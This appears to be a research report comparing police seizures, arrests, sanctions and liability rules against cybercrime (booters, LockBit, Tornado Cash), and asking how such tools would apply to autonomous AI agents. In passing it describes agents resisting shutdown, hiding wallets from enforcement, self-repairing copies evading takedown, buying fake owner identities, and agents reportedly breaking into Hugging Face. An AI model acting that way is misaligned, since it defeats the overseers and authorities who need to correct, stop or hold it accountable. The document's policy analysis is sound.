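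Copies that ran different models on unrelated machines might share nothing of the kind. They could also repair their own flaws, which Sality could not do. Defenders might capture the channel if the copies used a common one to distribute repairs, as German police did with Emotet's updates. But if each copy repaired itself separately, there would be no such channel, and defenders might have to find the copies one by one.

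## DDoS-for-hire and ransomware: arrests compared with seizures

In the Kelihos case, it is unclear whether the arrest or the takeover did the lasting damage. Services that sell DDoS attacks allow a better comparison of arrests and seizures, because researchers can count attacks before and after the police act.

A distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. A DDoS-for-hire service, or booter, sells these attacks to people who lack the skill to carry them out. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that about $20 buys a month of unlimited attacks, most of them five to ten minutes long. Customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or disconnect an opponent from a game. Many wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

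Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the sender's address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. These attacks use UDP, a way of sending data without first checking who is at the other end. Researchers can count the attacks by running decoy servers that look badly configured and recording the forged requests.

### Two waves of seizures

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names from 48 large booters, about half of all those operating. American authorities charged six people, and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December.

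Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police test and rank the booters beforehand, studied what happened next. The researchers hosted the notice shown to visitors on seized sites, which let them log the visits. Similarweb supplied traffic estimates for the other sites. To count UDP attacks, the researchers used two networks of decoy servers, Hopscotch and AmpPot. The security company Netscout provided customer alerts, which also cover other kinds of attacks. Every Monday the researchers recorded the attack totals that booters publish to attract customers. They also collected forum posts and Telegram messages.

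Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 reopened, half of them within 19 hours. Most used almost the same name with a different ending. The seizures had mainly redirected domain names, so an operator who still had his code could register a new name and carry on. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours, but the median time between registering a new name and reopening fell from eight hours to two.

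All of the second wave's targets returned, but most of them had already reopened once before. Less committed operators had dropped out in December, so the 100 per cent return rate does not show that seizures had stopped working on everyone else.

Twenty-three booters never reopened, but police had announced only seven arrests, so most of these operators presumably left for other reasons. The day after the first wave, someone on one booter's Telegram channel described the income as risky and expected more police action. Two operators openly gave up and tried to sell their domains and code or find freelance work. An AI agent running a booter could not be imprisoned, so it might reopen the service every time it was taken down.

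The booters that reopened lost most of their visitors. Before December 2022 the seized sites together had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks later their replacements had about 5,000. The paper describes this as a fall of 80 to 90 per cent, although the rounded daily figures suggest 75 to 80. Many customers probably couldn't find the new addresses. A popular directory of booters had shut itself down, booters were disappearing from search results, and operators announced their new domains mainly on Telegram.

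### Attacks fell, then recovered

To estimate how many attacks the seizures prevented, the researchers compared the weekly counts with what they would have expected from the trend and the time of year. In simplified form, their model is:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\text{attacks}_t] = \text{trend}_t + \text{season}_t + \beta \cdot \text{wave}_t$$

Here $\text{wave}_t$ is 1 during the weeks when the seizures may have had an effect and 0 otherwise. A coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the expected number of attacks by $e^{\beta}$. For Hopscotch, $\beta$ is −0.499 and $e^{-0.499}$ is about 0.61, so the estimated effect of the first wave is a 39 per cent fall in attacks. The table converts the other coefficients the same way and includes the model's estimate for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

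| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Modelled change, first wave | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks only | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

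Vu and colleagues summarise the result as a fall of 20 to 40 per cent. All four changes after the first wave were statistically significant. But the researchers chose the length of the affected period partly by testing different lengths on the data, which makes a significant result more likely.

Christmas is a bigger problem for measuring the effect of seizures. Police time these operations for the holidays because they expect more attacks when people are at home playing games. In the Hopscotch and Netscout counts, however, UDP attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, as they did a year later. The paper therefore presents its estimates as an upper limit.

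Netscout's figures for attacks over TCP, another protocol, suggest that the seizures had some effect. TCP attacks fell by about 20 per cent at Christmas 2021 but did not change significantly in December 2022, when UDP attacks fell. A quiet holiday would probably have reduced both kinds again, whereas taking down booters should mainly affect the UDP attacks associated with them.

The size of the fall is uncertain, but attacks returned to their earlier level after about six weeks. The second wave had no significant effect on any of the counts.

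The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both waves. They grew little after the first wave, and the recovery came mainly from new, smaller services. After an earlier takedown in December 2018, by contrast, a big booter took over much of the market. Seizures may therefore have kept individual businesses small without reducing the total number of attacks for long.

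### Fake services, warnings and adverts

To prepare for the first wave, the NCA had set up fake booters that customers might find when looking for a replacement. Anyone who registered got a warning instead of a working service, and investigators kept their details. British users could expect a call or a visit, and the NCA passed information about foreign users to police abroad, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023).

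The NCA revealed one of its fake DDoS-for-hire sites in March 2023 and refused to say how many others it had. Alan Merrett, of its cybercrime unit, said customers of such sites "can't be sure who is actually behind them". Krebs on Security (2023) described the aim as making customers more paranoid. The Dutch police had to run a whole market, Hansa, to create similar distrust, but the NCA needed only a convincing home page and a registration form.

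The fake sites had 7,001 visits over about two months. On their busiest day, 30 December 2022, they had 1,234, about a third as many as all the booters from the first wave and their replacements. Most of the interest faded within about a week. These figures can't measure the effect on trust, because nearly all the visits came before the NCA revealed what it was doing.

The evidence on trust comes mainly from forum posts and Telegram messages. On Hack Forums, a large forum for beginners, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than in a study five years earlier, when users had mostly joked about the skills of British police or dismissed them. Messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week. But people may write less because they are more careful, and forum users are not necessarily customers.

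Earlier research also found that inexpensive warnings could have some effect. From December 2017 to June 2018 the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

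Other operations put pressure on the companies that booters relied on. In October 2016 Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised, and the booters scattered across Discord and Telegram. PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, which sharply reduced their revenue and pushed them towards cryptocurrency. The takedown of December 2018 combined 15 domain seizures with three arrests, and attack numbers again recovered within weeks. A study of how forum users reacted to police crackdowns found only a minor deterrent effect. Some users said they had stopped, while others had changed their habits or moved to another site.

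A warning on a seized site only works if somebody reads it. In spring 2023, a program using one customer's key sent a seized booter about 500 orders a day for about six weeks, requesting three-hour attacks on the same few targets, although the site could no longer carry them out. Vu and colleagues think the customer was probably a reseller whose software had not detected the seizure. A more capable AI agent would presumably detect it, but a warning about British law might not stop the agent from ordering attacks.

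Police have continued to combine these methods. In April 2026 they took 53 domains offline, arrested four people and obtained databases with more than three million user accounts (Paganini, 2026, *Operation PowerOFF*). They also began sending warnings to about 75,000 users. American and Dutch agencies launched another advertising campaign at the same time (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*).

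Five months later, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, which called itself the longest-running service of its kind. They had already seized one of its domains in 2022, but the service kept running for almost four more years. Officials would not say whether they had arrested anyone (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Over eight years, the United States had charged 12 people in connection with booters and seized more than 100 domains.

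### LockBit: an attack on a criminal brand

LockBit's operator depended on the trust of other criminals. The group supplied ransomware to "affiliates", who paid to join, broke into organisations and shared the ransoms with it. The UK government says LockBit carried out a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks in 2023. In February 2024 the FBI was tracking $144 million in ransoms (Fortune, 2024), but a later estimate of LockBit's total takings exceeds $500 million.

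That month an international operation called Cronos took over LockBit's systems. The NCA gained control of the software that affiliates used to manage attacks and of the leak site where the group threatened to publish stolen files. Police also arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, according to Security Affairs' *More details about Operation Cronos that disrupted Lockbit operation*. They seized keys that could unlock victims' files and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

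The NCA kept LockBit's leak site open and used it to publish information about the group. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes how police exposed affiliates there and showed that LockBit had broken its promises of anonymity and data deletion. Affiliates who had relied on pseudonyms now knew that police had their account records.

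The seized data also gave affiliates and victims reasons to distrust LockBit. Of 194 affiliates, 75 had never negotiated with a victim and another 39 had negotiated but apparently received nothing, so more than half had paid thousands to join and apparently earned no ransom. Some victims paid and received software that failed to unlock their files, and LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment. In December 2022 it apologised for an attack on a children's hospital and claimed to have expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed and built 127 more attacks.

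The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published on 7 May 2024, reports that Britain, the United States and Australia that day named Dmitry Khoroshev as LockBitSupp, the group's alleged leader, and imposed sanctions on him. He was a 31-year-old living in the Russian city of Voronezh, and American prosecutors charged him with 26 offences, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The agency also reports that he had offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his identity, and that the United States was offering up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. He is not known to have been caught.

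Naming him was useful even without an arrest. Sanctions freeze any assets he has in the participating countries and can make it illegal for victims there to pay him. He also can't travel as freely, and his affiliates know that investigators have identified the man who was supposed to protect them.

### What LockBit did next

LockBit returned within about a week with a new leak site. The National Crime Agency said the group had padded it with old victims and attacks by other gangs. The agency also reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent since February, and that 69 affiliates were still active. The agency published these figures on the day the countries named Khoroshev, so they cover the two and a half months after the seizure and the exposure of the affiliates, and cannot reflect any effect of naming him.

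The agency was assessing its own operation, and the fall in affiliates may be smaller than it appears. The earlier total of 194 includes people who never built an attack. Measured from the 119 who had negotiated with victims, the fall to 69 would be 42 per cent rather than 64. Trend Micro, a security company, also concluded that the operation had significantly reduced LockBit's activity, despite the group's claims.

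By October 2024 police had also arrested an alleged LockBit developer while he was on holiday outside Russia, and British police had arrested an alleged affiliate and a suspected money launderer (Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*). In May 2025 unknown attackers defaced LockBit's affiliate pages and leaked a database connected to them, according to Akamai. This presumably further damaged LockBit's reputation for security, and the police do not seem to have been involved.

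LockBit was still operating in 2026. On 22 August, RansomLook's *Lockbit5* page showed 336 leak-site posts under the group's latest name, 18 of them from the previous 30 days. LockBit listed 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks in June, but between four and ten a week from early August (IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026)). These figures are based on LockBit's own claims, and the group has invented or recycled victims before.

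LockBit no longer dominates ransomware as it did in 2023, though SC Media overstates the case in saying that Cronos "dismantled" the group. On 14 August 2026, for example, Ransomware.live recorded 52 new victims across all groups. A group called The Gentlemen claimed 18 and Qilin claimed eight, while LockBit was not among the top three. One day is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the decline in LockBit's own posts.

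### Which effects lasted longest

| Method | Main evidence | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing domains | Booters, December 2022 and May 2023 | About six weeks for attacks; longer for the sites that never reopened |
| Seizing servers | LockBit, February 2024 | LockBit returned in about a week, but activity was still down in May |
| Arrest | Few cases without a seizure at the same time | Unclear; other services can replace the arrested operator's |
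| Public naming | Khoroshev, May 2024 | No separate measurement; LockBit was active more than two years later |
| Damaging trust | LockBit's affiliates and the NCA's fake booters | Possibly years for LockBit; uncertain for booters |

No method had a reliably permanent effect. The effects of seizures are the best measured, partly because a seizure has an exact date and websites are easy to count. Damage to trust may last longer. LockBit could replace its servers quickly, but its affiliates still knew that police had read their records. However, this evidence comes from only one ransomware group, and the same operation also seized its servers and froze its money.

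Research on botnets offers some support for seizures. Edwards and colleagues, as summarised by Ife and colleagues, measured spam from individual internet providers before and after botnet takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those that included a seizure seemed to work best over the long term. The booters, however, recovered in about six weeks even though police had seized their domains. The two results may be compatible, because a criminal loses more when police take his servers than when they redirect his web address. Hydra lost its servers and never reopened, although its sellers moved to other markets.

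The effect of arrests is harder to judge. Vu and colleagues argue that arresting individuals generally does little in this kind of market because it helps their competitors. Anyone with modest skills and a new domain can open a booter, and many operators were once customers. An arrest should matter more when the operator is hard to replace, as Levashov was at Kelihos. An operator who is one of several may be replaceable. In 2015, police arrested one of the people behind Dridex, a botnet that stole banking passwords, and redirected some of its traffic, but the botnet kept operating.

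Arrests may also make seizures more effective. The operators who quit in December 2022 had just seen police charge other people for doing the same job. Without that threat, more of them might have quickly returned under new domains. Counting only the arrested operators would miss this effect.

A fair comparison of arrests and seizures would test one method at a time on similar targets, but police combine them. In December 2022, booter customers faced seizures, news of arrests, fake sites and search adverts within a few weeks. LockBit lost servers, money, affiliates and its leader's anonymity within three months. Researchers can estimate the combined effect but can't reliably tell how much each method contributed.

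Police also choose their targets for practical reasons. In the first wave they concentrated on large booters, and 88 per cent of the domains they seized were registered in the United States, where the authorities could seize them quickly. They left out one booter because its attacks did not work in tests and another because its domains and hosting were abroad. LockBit's alleged leader lived in Russia, so naming him was partly a substitute for an arrest. If police tend to name the people they can't catch, naming will look less effective than arrest even when it does some good.

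Some criminals also move to places that researchers don't count. A customer who leaves a seized booter may buy attacks through a private chat channel, and an affiliate who leaves LockBit may work for Qilin under a new pseudonym. A fall in the number of attacks can hide a change in their strength. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that by September 2026 police action had helped to reduce the number of DDoS attacks, but large botnets and hijacked cloud servers were making the remaining ones more intense.

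## Tornado Cash: enforcement without a human defendant

Tornado Cash is a mixing service on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. When police seized LockBit's servers, the group had to rent new ones, but police can't disrupt the core of Tornado Cash this way because thousands of computers around the world hold copies of its programs, known as smart contracts. Roman Storm and two other developers launched the service in 2019, and in 2020 they gave up their power to change its main contracts.

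Mixing takes four steps:

1. A user pays a fixed amount into a pool, along with a scrambled version of a secret number.
2. Other people pay the same amount into the same pool.
3. Later, the user submits a mathematical proof that he knows the secret behind one of the deposits. The proof does not reveal which one.
4. The contract pays the amount to a new address, which has no visible link to the old one.

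The new address usually has no money for the transaction fee, so a third party called a relayer can submit the withdrawal and keep a small share of it. But nobody has to approve the withdrawal, so there is no employee whom a court could order to refuse it.

### Can the government sanction a program?

In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Prosecutors later accused Storm of helping to launder more than $1 billion, so the higher figure may include lawful deposits. The ban covered the service's website address and associated wallet addresses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). The ban also named 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which nobody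 could change.

Six users sued the Treasury. They lost in a Texas district court but won on appeal in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, so the outcome depended on whether the unchangeable contracts were property. Levin, McDonald and colleagues set out the court's reasons in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. Nobody can own the contracts, because nobody can stop anyone else from using them. They are not contracts in the legal sense either, because an agreement needs two parties and one side here is only code. They are also not services, which the court thought required human effort.

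The judges also pointed out that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The ban stopped only people and companies that obeyed American law, and everyone else could still use the pools.

The ruling clearly protects only contracts that nobody can change, and the court did not decide whether OFAC could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. The court's reasoning would probably not cover the many online collectives that keep some control over the networks they run, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. A similar case was pending in another appeals court when the Treasury lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025.

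Most AI agents would be easier to sanction than the pools in one respect, because a host can shut out an agent that runs on its rented server, and a person could own the money in the agent's wallet. But the law requires a foreign person or country to have an interest in the property, which may not be true of an agent that nobody owns. If services need human effort, the work an agent sells might not count as a service either. Congress could change both rules, and the court said that filling such gaps was Congress's job.

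Even an "unchangeable" contract depends on people agreeing to leave it alone. In 2016 somebody drained millions of dollars from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. As Hu and Fangting note, stopping that one contract took a disputed change to the whole network, which split in two. Few of Ethereum's users would accept such a split every time police wanted a contract stopped.

### The developers on trial

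Although the developers could not switch off the pools, authorities could still arrest them. Dutch police detained Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and a court later sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. The judges rejected the argument that he could not be held responsible for software he no longer controlled, because he and his colleagues had designed it to work that way. He appealed. American prosecutors charged Storm and the third developer, Roman Semenov, in 2023. Semenov is not known to have been caught.

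The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) lists three charges against Storm: conspiracy to launder money, conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and conspiracy to violate sanctions law. In August 2025, the jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two.

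A retrial on those two charges will begin on 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Together, the charges carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm has asked the judge to acquit him, but she had not ruled by late August 2026. He still faces sentencing on the conviction, which carries up to five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group that supports him.

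The conviction doesn't contradict the appeals court, which considered only whether the contracts were property. Prosecutors accused Storm of running a business around the contracts. They said he and Semenov had paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and made millions of dollars from it.

Storm's supporters reply that he wrote a tool and other people misused it. The DeFi Education Fund warned the judge that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power" over developers when third parties misuse their code, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. His lawyers cite a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for its customers' music piracy. Storm has complained that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer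 in 2022. In February 2026, members of both parties in Congress backed a bill to protect developers from prosecution.

The objection has some force against punishing developers merely because their program exists, but less against punishing people who kept earning from the service and running parts of it. Courts have had less trouble with mixers that had an operator in the ordinary sense. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, which took custody of its customers' coins, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026 (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

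### What police get from an arrest

Arresting an operator usually stops him from working and gives police a way into his system. The arrests of Storm and Pertsev stopped their work on Tornado Cash but didn't give police a way into it, because there was no password that could close the pools.

Custody keeps a person from rebuilding an operation, as it probably did with Peter Levashov and the Kelihos botnet. Police can hold a computer with an AI agent on it, but any copies elsewhere will keep running. Extradition is similarly limited. It brings a suspect to the country that wants to try him, but if software is in another country, the local police have to seize it.

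A guilty plea spares prosecutors a trial, and a plea bargain often comes with testimony against others. Prosecutors can't strike such a bargain with an AI agent because it faces no sentence. Its records may partly replace a witness's testimony, since developers can design agents to log everything they do. Some agents also write out their reasoning, though what they write does not always match how they reached a decision.

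An agent's keys may be harder to obtain than those of Hansa's administrators, because some processors have a sealed area where an agent can create and store them. If the seal works, not even the person who deployed the agent can read the keys.

Courts can also confiscate a convicted criminal's assets, as a Russian court did when it took property worth a billion roubles from one of Hydra's founders. This kind of forfeiture requires a conviction, and without one the state has to proceed against the property itself. Deterrence is harder to assess because it depends on how an agent would respond to the threat of a penalty.

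### Tools that need no defendant

Police and courts can still act when they have nobody to charge, and all the methods in the table have worked at least once.

| Tool | A real use | Who still had to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure warrant | In 2021 the FBI took back 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom paid by Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company | Unclear; the FBI had the private key but did not say how it got it |
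| Forfeiture action against property | In 2020 the United States sued for about 69,370 bitcoin stolen from Silk Road | The unnamed hacker, who agreed to hand it over |
| Domain seizure | American authorities took 49 booter domains in December 2022 | Domain registries |
| Court order against unnamed defendants | In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 "John Does" over the Waledac botnet and had 277 domains disconnected | The registry, VeriSign |
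| Sanctions | OFAC banned dealings with Tornado Cash in 2022 | Users, exchanges and other companies |
| Duties on companies that handle payments | Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking money-laundering rules and agreed to pay more than $4 billion | Exchange staff, who must check customers and report suspicious payments |

Nearly all of these tools depend on somebody obeying a court or a regulator. That person is usually easier to persuade than a criminal's colleague, who may need the promise of a shorter prison sentence. A registry employee has no loyalty to a botnet, and an exchange that refuses to comply can lose its licence. To avoid such companies, an agent would have to find hosts and exchanges that ignore court orders.

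Cryptocurrency is the hardest asset to seize. A judge can rule that the government owns an agent's bitcoin, but moving it requires the private key. This is why the Silk Road hacker's consent mattered, even though the lawsuit was formally against the coins. The issuers of some digital currencies can freeze them. After the Tornado Cash sanctions, Circle, which issues a dollar-backed coin called USDC, froze the USDC at the listed addresses. It could not freeze Tornado Cash's ether, Ethereum's own currency.

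Forfeiture might be legally easier when an AI agent has no owner. Anyone with a claim to the property can normally contest the case, but an agent that the law doesn't recognise as a person cannot file a claim. If nobody else came forward, the government would probably win a judgment against the wallet by default, though it might be unable to open it.

### Would a penalty mean anything to an agent?

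*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines the usual ways to discipline someone who acts on another's behalf: dismissal, fines, imprisonment and damage to their reputation. Dismissing an AI agent means switching it off, which may be expensive if a business relies on it and difficult if the agent resists. The other penalties work only if the agent minds losing something, and by default AI agents do not value money or freedom for their own sake. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize."

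Developers could try to build agents that care about their own money and freedom, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

Kolt also argues that many harms come from incompetence rather than bad motives, and that punishment does little to reduce incompetence. This described agents better in early 2025 than it does now. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which required considerable skill.

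Governments fine companies even though companies, like AI agents, do not feel punishment. Kolt acknowledges that scholars have noticed this parallel. But the people who make a company's decisions can lose their bonuses or jobs, and an agent without an owner has nobody in that position.

A better reply to Kolt is that an agent can respond to a penalty without minding it. Qu and colleagues describe agents whose developers give them a lasting goal, such as earning revenue or staying in operation. Such an agent might avoid fraud if it expected that fraud would get its wallet frozen and keep it from reaching its goal. It might instead hide the wallet. Its choice would depend, as a human criminal's would, on how likely it thought detection was. Kolt's warning about agents that resist control would still apply.

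Kolt's later article, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), turns from punishing agents to designing them to follow the law. He argues that an agent's actions either comply with the law or break it, whatever the agent's legal status. New laws in California and New York already refer to AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Training an agent to obey the law could prevent harm without the threat of punishment, but it offers much less protection against someone who deliberately releases an agent without that training.

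### A legal identity and a bond

Some scholars suggest giving agents a limited legal identity, somewhat like a company's. Qu and colleagues consider a version in which people could sue an agent and courts could fine it or order it to stop. The agent would also have to carry insurance or deposit a bond, a sum it would lose if it caused harm. The purpose would be to give victims a party to claim against, and it would not imply that the agent had human-like rights.

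The main objection is that this could protect the people behind the agent. Somebody could release an agent with little money, let it take the risks and leave victims to sue an agent that can't pay. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and also hold liable anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it, especially if that person had left out required safeguards.

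That answers the objection when such a person exists and can be found. When there is none, the answer depends entirely on the bond, and regulators would have to set its size before they knew what the agent might do. An agent released to commit crimes would also have no reason to post a bond unless it could not get service without one.

### Refusing service to agents nobody answers for

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties every AI agent to at least one identified person or company. Existing technical standards can confirm that an agent is genuine and has permission to use a system, but they can't establish who is legally responsible for it. Under the proposal, software would check each of the agent's actions against rules attached to its registration. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and revoking an agent's registration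 would work as a legal kill switch.

This approach would make it harder for an unregistered agent to rent a server or sell its work, even if the agent fears nothing. But it works only if enough companies take part, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system among its limits. Qu and colleagues expect control by cloud companies and governments to make self-funding agents rarer, but they doubt it could eliminate them, since an agent can spread across providers and countries. That would still help police, because an agent with fewer places to run is easier to find and stop.

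Registration would also create demand for fake owners. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to pass face or fingerprint checks for it, and registers an invented person as its owner, with perfect paperwork. Stricter checks make each fake identity harder to obtain but also more valuable, so Hu and Fangting see no natural end to the contest between regulators and forgers.

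Their scenario is fiction, but criminals already hire people to open bank accounts and lend their names to companies. A register would not stop an agent from doing the same. But it would give police a list of names and a record of who had passed each check, so they could look for the real people the agent had paid even if the owner did not exist.

### Agents that outlive their owners

A blockchain doesn't show whether a wallet's owner is alive, so a self-funding agent on one could keep running after its owner dies. In one of Hu and Fangting's scenes, a family has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address where it can serve the order on the agent.

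One response is a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on Ethereum to have a human owner and a named heir. When a register confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified members of the register vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common control.

Hu and Fangting then describe the risks of their own idea. A thief could bribe the people who certify deaths and inherit an agent from somebody who is still alive. Someone holding a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the agent's income. Worst of all, an heir who would automatically receive a valuable agent when its owner dies has a motive for murder. More witnesses and a waiting period would reduce these risks but bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

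Ordinary inheritance creates some of the same temptations, and countries still allow it. Enforcement is the harder problem, because the standard binds only agents that adopt it. For agents that don't, Hu and Fangting look to the law on wild animals. A state could make abandoning an agent an offence, or let whoever captures an ownerless one keep it. It could also treat dangerous agents as an invasive species and keep them out of the places they need, for example by having currency issuers freeze their money.

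### Suing the developer or deployer

Courts currently treat AI as somebody's product or tool. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face, that allegedly involved its agents. The state says the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

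Blycha and colleagues argue that the law generally requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. This is their reply to developers who may argue that they could not have predicted what an agent would do. After several published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a company can hardly claim that it was unaware of the possibility.

This argument gets weaker as an agent changes. If the agent has rewritten its own methods, and its copies have done the same, a victim may struggle to connect the harm to anything the developer did years earlier. Responsibility may also be divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the user who started it.

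Strict liability would avoid part of this problem by making the deployer pay whether or not he was careless, but a victim would still have to prove whose agent it was. Blycha and colleagues also worry that strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all unless there were a practical way to manage and insure the risk. That effect might be acceptable for agents designed to run without supervision, because the person who releases one is choosing to give up control. The Dutch judges took a similar view of Pertsev.

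Liability works best against identifiable companies with assets and a reputation to protect. Qu and colleagues doubt that it would deter someone who released an agent anonymously out of ideology or malice, particularly if releasing it was cheap.

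## AI agents: how much they need human helpers

Closing an account or questioning a courier disrupts an AI agent's operation only if the agent depends on them. There is no well-documented case of an agent without an owner running a criminal business, so nobody knows from experience how many human helpers one would need. The closest evidence comes from agents that still had a company supporting them.

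### Spore.fun: agents with their own wallets

Marvin Tong and Phala Network, which rents out secure servers, opened the Spore.fun experiment to the public in December 2024. Its agents hold their own money and keep the keys to their wallets in a processor's sealed area. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, reading the original agent's posts, tracing payments and interviewing the developers.

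A new agent issues a digital token, promotes it on the social network X, and rents its server with money from people who buy the token. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with slightly different settings. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent deletes itself. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but by May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

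Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". People in fact provided a great deal:

- Speculators supplied the income by buying tokens.
- Phala's servers ran the agents.
- The developers wrote software patches when "snipers", who were fast traders or their bots, started buying up new tokens the moment they appeared. The first patch annoyed honest buyers, so the developers wrote another.
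- X supplied the audience. It limits how much an account can post, can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic, and requires a verified phone number from anyone who uses its developer tools.
- Token holders voted on the character of an agent's offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

The developers also kept a switch that could end any agent.

Some of this help would matter less today. A current agent could probably write its own patch against snipers, a task that took human programmers several attempts in early 2025. But better programming skills would not have given the agents buyers or a phone number.

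### RentAHuman: many workers, little work

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. An agent can search the list of workers, post a task and keep the payment in escrow until the worker sends proof, such as a photograph. Semafor describes how an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

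RentAHuman's best-known figures are counts of workers. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the company reported 539,000 workers within two weeks and 776,000 by July. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of completed jobs.

The amount of work on offer is much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings that were public on 20 February. One listing can hire hundreds of people, for example to follow a social media account, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total. The site's home page showed the same number as its total of "bounties", its word for tasks. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, compares 11,300 bounties with 590,000 workers. Those bounties are probably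 places too, which would make the number of separate tasks far lower.

Few of the places were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8 per cent, although another count in their paper, of 295 filled places, would make it 2.4 per cent. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed but had hired nobody for 35 of them. One of the researchers tried a task himself, following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also earned nothing.

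In March, Tani gave a higher figure, saying that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Both accounts could be true if agents booked many workers directly or if finished listings disappeared from the site, but her figure comes only from the company.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are agents. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels built for software. One account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests a program. But people and programs can both use either those channels or the ordinary website. The site labeled the poster as human in 300 cases, including all 99 that came through the software channels, so its labels don't help identify agents.

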